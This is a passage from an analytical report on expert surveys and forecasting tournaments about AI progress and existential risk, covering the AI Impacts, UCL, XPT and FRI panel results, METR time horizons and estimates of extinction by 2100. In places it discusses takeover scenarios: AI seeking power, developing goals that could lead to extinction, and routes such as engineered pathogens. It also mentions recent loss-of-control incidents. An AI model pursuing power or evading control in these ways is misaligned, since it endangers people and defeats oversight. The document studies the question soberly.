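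Karger and colleagues, who ran a forecasting tournament, found the most extreme effect of this kind. They showed some college graduates the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than estimates in the usual format. Grace answers that somebody who means 0.0001% would type 0 or 1 into a percentage box, not 5, and that only one study has found the effect. The first point addresses people who have a tiny number in mind and no good way to enter it, but not people who have no settled number and make one up from whatever the question shows them. Grace has some evidence that making up numbers this way doesn't explain all the answers, because respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had probably seen such comparisons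 before, gave similar or slightly higher probabilities than the rest.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because its questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Grace concedes that respondents gave a single probability for extinction and severe disempowerment together, and that some of their comments suggest they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. So the survey doesn't measure the probability of AI takeover itself. The most relevant question was about which of eleven traits at least some leading AI systems will have in 2043. The median respondent thought only one of them, "take actions to attain power", was less likely than not, and Carlsmith's fourth step depends on that trait.

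### Median and mean

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose five researchers give probabilities of 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 17.2%. If the most worried researcher lowers their answer from 60% to 20%, the mean falls to 9.2% and the median stays at 5%.

The real answers are lopsided in the same way. For extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", the median was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The standard deviation was 23 percentage points, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points. The median describes a typical respondent better than the mean does, but neither figure is close to a consensus. Half of the researchers who answered gave 5% or more, but it would be inaccurate to say that researchers think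 the chance is 5%.

Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can also stay the same while many of the answers around it change. The median probability given to extremely bad effects of high-level machine intelligence was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These falls aren't strong evidence that researchers became less worried, because the mean for extinction from "future AI advances" rose from 15.7% to 16.2% over the same period. However, only 149 people answered that version of the question in 2022.

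The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely good outcome changed more clearly, halving from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and staying there in 2023. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

### From results to headlines

When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it highlighted six findings, starting with the earlier dates for human-level AI. Many journalists focused on extinction instead. According to Scientific American, the headlines in early January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. They omitted that the question also covered disempowerment and that the answers varied enormously. VentureBeat's headline was about timing, and gave AI a 50% chance of beating humans at all tasks in 20 years. In answers to the question about occupations, the date for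 a 50% chance was more than 90 years away.

Headlines sometimes misreport what survey respondents said. Improve the News' *Survey* ran under the heading "36% of Researchers Fear 'Nuclear Level' AI Catastrophe". The number seems to come from a 2022 survey of 327 people who had published at computational linguistics conferences, about 5% of those the organisers wanted to reach. Of these, 118 agreed it is "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. People can find something plausible without fearing it much, and the 36% is a share of the language-processing specialists who responded, not of AI researchers in general.

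Reassuring headlines can overstate the data just as much. The UCL team titled its summary *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. But the 3% is the share of respondents who chose existential risk as their single greatest worry, which leaves out anyone who was concerned about it but worried more about something else.

### How 3% and 5% can both be right

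O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three for each answer. Malicious use was the most common (10.6% of answers), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers, or about 126, and alignment and control, a separate category, in 4.0%, or about 150.

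The two smaller categories are close in meaning. Together they come to at most 7.4%, which would rank fourth, just ahead of jobs. Keeping them separate is defensible, since people can worry that a hiring system is badly aligned without worrying about extinction, but it makes 3% the narrowest reading of the team's own results.

Even 7.4% would not conflict with a median of 5%, because researchers who name their greatest worry are ranking risks, not estimating their probability. If every researcher thought that AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and was almost certain to fill politics with misinformation, they might all name misinformation. The share naming existential risk would then be zero, while the median probability would be 5%. If instead 3.4% of researchers were sure that AI would kill everyone and the rest thought it impossible, the share would be 3.4% and the median probability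 would be zero. The UCL result therefore provides almost no information about the median.

AI Impacts asked 1,345 of its survey respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. The rest of the top five were dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian control of populations, and economic inequality. AI systems with badly chosen goals didn't make the top five. Researchers in the same survey who worry mostly about people misusing AI can still think there is a one in twenty chance of something as bad as extinction.

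The two surveys also had similar results on the balance of good and bad. In the UCL survey, 87% said the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and 9% said the risks are greater. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

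The two teams disagree mostly about whether to ask for probabilities at all. O'Donovan and colleagues think that doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides their uncertainty and their differences. Kahneman and Klein's work supports the first criticism, since nobody has had practice at predicting takeovers. The second applies more to the headlines than to Grace and colleagues, who publish the whole spread of answers. A question that allows only one worry also hides much of what researchers think.

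Grace accepts that the numbers are rough and probably unreliable as forecasts. She uses them to test the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the probabilities don't need to be accurate for that. More than a thousand published researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, which disproves the assumption whatever the majority who didn't respond believe. It doesn't show that the thousand are right or that their view is typical. Of the people AI Impacts asked, 55% said that concerns about future risks from AI are due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

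Critics also point to AI Impacts' funding, some of which came from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and reasoning and treats AI as a major existential threat. Grace replies that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, to reduce bias, and that funding for such work has been easy to find. The better defence is that AI Impacts publishes its questions, recruitment methods and counts, so critics can look for bias directly. The UCL team has commitments too. It presents its result as a "corrective" to the AI safety field's focus on long-term risks and argues that researchers see AI as a "normal technology". Readers can likewise check the team's categories for bias.

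### Other groups give other answers

Groups with similar descriptions can give different answers to the same question. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022. The respondents' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, less than half of AI Impacts' figure.

People who work on AI safety give much higher numbers. In a February 2026 poll of 59 AI safety leaders, the median was 25%. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas, had them read memos by the best-known proponents of those ideas, and then presented the results as agreement among leaders. The poll also can't show how much of the leaders' concern comes from what they have learned and how much from the worries that drew them to AI safety. Field's survey has the same limitation. Its least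 concerned participants were also the least familiar with safety ideas, which could mean that learning about the danger makes people worry or that worried people learn about it.

O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three other surveys that did not include extinction probabilities. Among 475 AAAI members, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is relevant to when the danger might arrive, but someone who doubts scaling can still expect another method to produce AGI. Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they see risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public. The Pew Research Center compared 1,013 AI experts with the American public and found the experts more optimistic, though both groups wanted more regulation. These results describe general attitudes and can't be converted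 into a p(doom).

| Respondents | Date | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 524 authors at two AI conferences (Zhang and colleagues) | 2019 | Probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome | Median 2% |
| 327 computational linguistics researchers | 2022 | Is an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century? | 36% agree |
| 2,704 authors at six AI venues (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome | Median 5%, mean 9% |
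| 3,718 authors of AI papers (UCL) | June to July 2024 | Greatest worry about AI | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
| 475 AAAI members | published 2025 | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |
| 2,352 AI scientists (Bao and colleagues) | published 2025 | Perceived risks and benefits | 41% see both as high |
| 1,013 AI experts (Pew) | published 2025 | Effects on society, and regulation | More optimistic than the public, but also want more regulation |
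| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Probability of existential catastrophe | Median 25% |

### Surveys from 2026

Most of these results are already old for a field that changes so fast. More recently, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*. The project behind it began in October 2025 with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. In the think tank's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the limit they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. Each person set their own limit, so the 61% could include both somebody who thinks the probability is 1% and somebody who thinks it is 50%. The lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, notes that recent incidents involving loss of control of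 advanced models happened after the survey closed and would probably have influenced the answers.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports on a more recent survey that did question AI researchers, more than half of whom favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In the 2024 UCL survey, about 40% disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025).

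The figures of 35%, 40% and more than 50% are not enough to establish a rising trend, though opinion may well have moved that way. The three surveys questioned different groups of people, and somebody who is happy with the current speed could disagree with "as quickly as possible" without wanting to slow anything down. Putting the same questions to similar people again would make a trend much easier to establish. AI Impacts did this in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon", and they don't appear to have been published since.

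## How accurate expert forecasts of AI have been

Nobody can score a forecast of an AI takeover, but the deadlines have now passed for well over a hundred forecasting questions about AI, on topics such as exam scores and company revenue. Experts' forecasts on these questions are the closest thing they have to a track record. They have most often erred by underestimating how well AI systems would do on tests of ability. Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

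### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes four stages:

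1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could then revise.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated and revised again.
4. Each group saw the forecasts and arguments of the other groups and could revise a last time.

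The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030. They couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people, so for distant dates they also rewarded the participants who best predicted one another's forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes a weakness in this method. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting what superforecasters would say, but they are a small social group and had already spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

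Participants could also win prizes for well-argued explanations, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. One participant blamed the format, in which teammates were mostly anonymous and could take more than a week to reply.

The experts who finished were probably not typical of their fields. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

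### What the tournament's forecasters got wrong

The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
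| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but their Olympiad forecast was still poor. Their forecast of 8.6% got a Brier score of 0.84, where lower is better, and a forecast of 2.3% got 0.95. Guessing 50% with no knowledge would have scored 0.25. The four results are also not fully independent, because better language models lay behind all of them. A forecaster who failed to foresee that one development would have been wrong on all four.

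Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about as well as a tournament participant at the third percentile.

Climate technology helps explain why the experts had no overall lead. As with AI, they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this time they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide straight from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million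 from experts. An expert who expects rapid change in their own field may be well informed or just enthusiastic, and the results on the AI questions alone aren't enough to tell which.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The comparison somewhat favors these methods, because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, experts who forecast next year's AI scores should at least explain why their forecasts depart from the trend.

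The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median helps when some people guess too high and others too low. Suppose an AI system will score 60 on a test and three people predict 30, 55 and 95. Their errors average about 23 points, but the median prediction is only 5 points out. Now suppose the system will score 90 and they predict 30, 55 and 80. Their errors average 35 points and the median is also 35 points out, because everyone guessed too low. Forecasters of AI benchmarks also guessed too low, and asking more of them wouldn't have fixed this.

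Participants' accuracy barely correlated with how much danger they saw by 2100, so these scores are little help in choosing between the tournament's conflicting estimates of extinction risk.

### A panel that answers every month

The tournament recorded opinion at one point in time. In the summer of 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions every month to more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and a comparison group from the general public. Most of its questions have distant deadlines, but a few forecasts already look wrong.

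One forecast was about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey conducted in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

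A reader of the article pointed out that this version of the test had only fifteen problems, so 33% means five solved. Earlier models had solved three different problems between them, though no single model had solved more than one, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems that some AI system could already solve. This makes the jump in ability look smaller, but the forecast was still too low. A prediction of 14% amounts to about two problems, and the experts could have seen that different models were already solving different ones. Forecasts also varied widely around the median, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

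Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel reconsidered a question from its first survey about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. On Nate Silver's scale, which the question uses, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 includes agriculture, and level 10 includes the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

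These changes are modest, but they continue a longer trend. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down by more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates for AGI. Language models largely drafted this RAND review under the researchers' direction. The review treats the agreement between these methods as a stronger signal than any one of them because it considers them independent. They are probably less independent than that, since the people who answer surveys also read the models and watch the markets.

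Forecasters who have taken account of all the available evidence should be surprised in both directions, so they should move their predicted dates later about as often as earlier. A long run of revisions in one direction could come from a series of real surprises, but it could also mean that many experts have been slow to react to what they already knew.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

The same survey asked about the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR grades tasks by how long they take human experts, then estimates the task length at which a model has a given success rate. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds at about 80% of the software tasks that take human experts three hours.

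When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the longest horizon had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

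AI systems have kept improving since then. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updated METR's measurements with a harder set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially and that time horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months. If the 80% horizon kept doubling at that pace after May, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of December. At the slower average pace of 2019 to 2025, a little under two doublings a year, it would reach nearly 7 hours. Both figures are extrapolations, but even the lower one is about twice the experts' forecast.

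The panel's longer forecast looks just as cautious. The median expert gave AI a 50% chance of reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it the same chance by 2028. At the two paces above, AI would reach eight hours in late October 2026 or early 2027. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on this question, the reverse of what happened in the tournament.

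People who work closely with the measure have also underestimated how fast it would rise. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes her prediction as much too conservative.

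The estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because, as METR (2026) acknowledges, its task suite had relatively few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026) adds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal multiples aren't equally hard, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That problem matters less here because the panel's question covers horizons above the easier range. None of this changes who made the better forecast, because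 the panel was predicting METR's estimate, but it limits what we can infer about AI from that estimate.

The measure also covers mostly work that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments. Carlsmith's first step depends on engineering, strategy and persuasion, and progress on software tasks is weaker evidence about the last two.

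### Will AI help to solve a Millennium Prize problem?

In 2025 the panel estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven famous math problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering a million dollars for solving each. Mathematicians had by then solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. For 2030, the median expert answered 20.4% and the median superforecaster 20.5%.

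Two sets of rules decide the outcome. For a solution to count, the Clay institute must accept it, which requires three things:

- A qualifying outlet has published the solution.
- At least two years have passed since publication.
- Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

The AI's help counts only if five specialists in the field agree that its contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without the AI.

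Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He started with the rules, which require a two-year wait between publication and the award. A solution would have to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027, and he put the chance of that at 2%. For the Poincaré conjecture, the wait was seven years.

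For the later dates, he first looked at how often such problems are solved. They had been open for about a hundred years on average, and only one of the seven had been solved, which suggested a low probability. He wasn't sure how much to infer from AI's scores on mathematical tests, because the seven problems take deep thought over long periods. But he also kept in mind that things people find very hard can be easy for machines.

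A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland most. Hassabis said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Later press reports suggested he meant the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype or a serious report from somebody with inside knowledge. He settled on 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, and thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

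On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Hassabis had predicted the timing to within a few months, though a rival company found the solution.

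AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, but the panel's question is still open. If a qualifying journal publishes the proof in early 2027, the Clay institute could accept it in early 2029 at the earliest. Publication after 2028, or another seven-year wait, would miss the 2030 deadline. The five specialists might also have to consider a dispute over credit when they decide whether the AI's contribution was original. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

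The 20.4% is hard to interpret because it combines the chance that AI helps to find a solution in time with the chance that the Clay institute then accepts it before the deadline. An expert who put the second chance at 40% would need to put the first at 51% to arrive at 20.4%, while an expert who put the second at 80% would need only 25.5%. Both would have given the same forecast, even though one thought a solution by about 2028 more likely than not and the other thought it unlikely. Mayland suspected that the question's detailed terms had lowered the panel's forecasts.

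The timing of the Clay institute's decision could also distort the scores. If the institute accepts the proof by the end of 2030, Mayland's 40% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.36 and the experts' median forecast will get 0.63 (lower is better). If it takes longer, the experts will score better, with 0.04 to his 0.16, even though his reasoning was closer to what happened in mathematics.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

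Expert forecasts can also be misreported. In its first survey, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days. Panel members then estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. When the institute published the results in November 2025, it reported this predicted share of panel members as the probability that the average expert gave to rapid progress.

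Expecting 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress is different from thinking there is a 23% chance that most of the panel will. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress in 2030. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that AI advances so dramatically that everyone chooses it, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both expect an average vote of 23%, but the first sees no chance of most of the panel choosing rapid progress, while the second sees a 23% chance. Similarly, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate has a 90% chance of winning.

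After critics pointed this out, the institute, to its credit, corrected its report within weeks to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid description. The institute worded the question this way because a vote at the end of 2030 gives it something definite to score. But anybody who quotes the original version as a probability misreports what the experts forecast.

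One critic also complained that even the slow description assumed too much progress, and that panel members who expected less had no option to choose. That description included AI handling about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. But it also described AI as rarely finding new solutions to difficult problems, and within a year the Navier–Stokes proof made that part look too slow.

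### Forecasts that were too high

Some groups do not underestimate AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The respondents were also unusually worried, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction.

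| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
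| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Epoch AI concludes that these forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks, which is a little generous. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but later raised that figure to 72.6%. Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, two were more than ten points too low and one was seven points too high. This is still a better record than the tournament's, though the comparison isn't quite fair because these forecasters were looking only a year ahead and had already seen the progress of 2023 and 2024.

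The review gives little reason to think that their success supports their fears. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could be chance. Someone can also predict test scores well and still be wrong about what those scores will lead to.

Outside the benchmarks, respondents erred in both directions. Their revenue forecast was about half the real figure, partly because they started from an outdated number, but tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. The median respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. But respondents expected far more public alarm than there was. Some thought that job losses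 and worries about AI safety would push the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem above 5%.

An older set of forecasts shows a similar contrast. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error. Across all 69 questions, the forecasts were not detectably too high or too low overall.

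Prieto doubts that some of those measures are very informative about AI. For instance, the computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. So the best-supported finding is only that people underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. The evidence that they overestimate AI's practical importance is weaker, and the 2025 revenue figures suggest the opposite.

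Driverless taxis will provide another test of adoption forecasts. They made about 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States at the end of 2024. The panel's median expert expects 7.3% in 2027, while Mayland expects 2.2%, assuming the share doubles every year. He thinks AI abilities accumulate faster than they are put to use, because companies have to build vehicles and deal with regulators city by city.

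The two kinds of error matter for different parts of the takeover argument. Experts' record on benchmarks suggests that Carlsmith's first step, the arrival of highly capable systems, could come sooner than their median dates imply. The second and fifth steps depend on how quickly companies and governments hand work over to AI, and on how people respond when something goes wrong. Those questions are more like the ones about revenue, which the same 421 people guessed far too low, and public concern, which they guessed far too high.

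## Whether anyone can estimate the probability of extinction

Someone who predicts exam scores and company revenue well may have no skill at predicting human extinction. The organisers of the 2022 tournament wanted to know whether forecasters with one skill also have the other, so they asked the same people both short-range questions and questions about 2100.

### The tournament's estimates

The organisers counted an outcome as extinction if AI killed everyone or cut the world's population below 5,000, and as a catastrophe if AI killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar reports the median answers:

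| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The questions about extinction and catastrophe don't measure the probability of AI takeover, because a takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would not count as either.

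Part of the gap comes from different views about when advanced AI will arrive. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070, meaning AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or that transforms the world as much. Under this assumption, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the experts who replied. The experts' median was still six times higher, so most of the disagreement is about what happens once such systems exist. Forecasters who gave low numbers argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Those who gave high numbers listed engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and thought AI might need to succeed only once.

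The groups agreed more about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

### Why four months of debate changed so little

Prizes for persuasive arguments did not bring the two sides together. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing score. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how much long-range AI risk other participants saw. The first finding is weak evidence of bias. Hardly anyone who fears a takeover thinks the AI of 2022 could have carried one out, so even unbiased believers would make alarming long-range forecasts and ordinary short-range ones.

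A person's estimate may also reflect their general outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who saw more danger from AI also tended to see more from pandemics and nuclear weapons. They may share a belief that civilisation is fragile, or they may tend to worry more in general.

Short-range accuracy doesn't show which side to trust either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scores, it was almost unrelated to how much long-range risk people saw, so neither side can claim the better forecasters. This leaves open whether short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts, because scores on 38 questions measure skill only roughly and nobody knows what will happen by 2100.

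The organisers' other measure of skill, how well people predicted one another's forecasts, supports the low estimates. The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.088%, and the best fifth of experts gave it 0.24%. But that group of experts had only five people, and predicting what others believe about extinction is a different skill from predicting extinction itself. By contrast, thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong short-range records, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no catastrophe comes before AI capable of it. Some members joined Samotsvety through social connections, which made the group lean more towards effective altruism.

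### A second attempt at persuasion

In April and May 2023 the tournament's organisers tried again, with fewer people and only on AI risk. They brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The concerned participants were all domain experts, found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

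The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would most change each side's estimate. Most of these questions were due to be answered by 2030.

The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The fall wasn't all due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

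Misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow:

- how long it will take AI to get far beyond humans in every relevant field
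- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing every last human would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two sides gave similar probabilities (40% and 30%) to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Many of the sceptics therefore expected serious harm eventually, but thought it would come slowly. One of them called even a 1% risk "a high risk".

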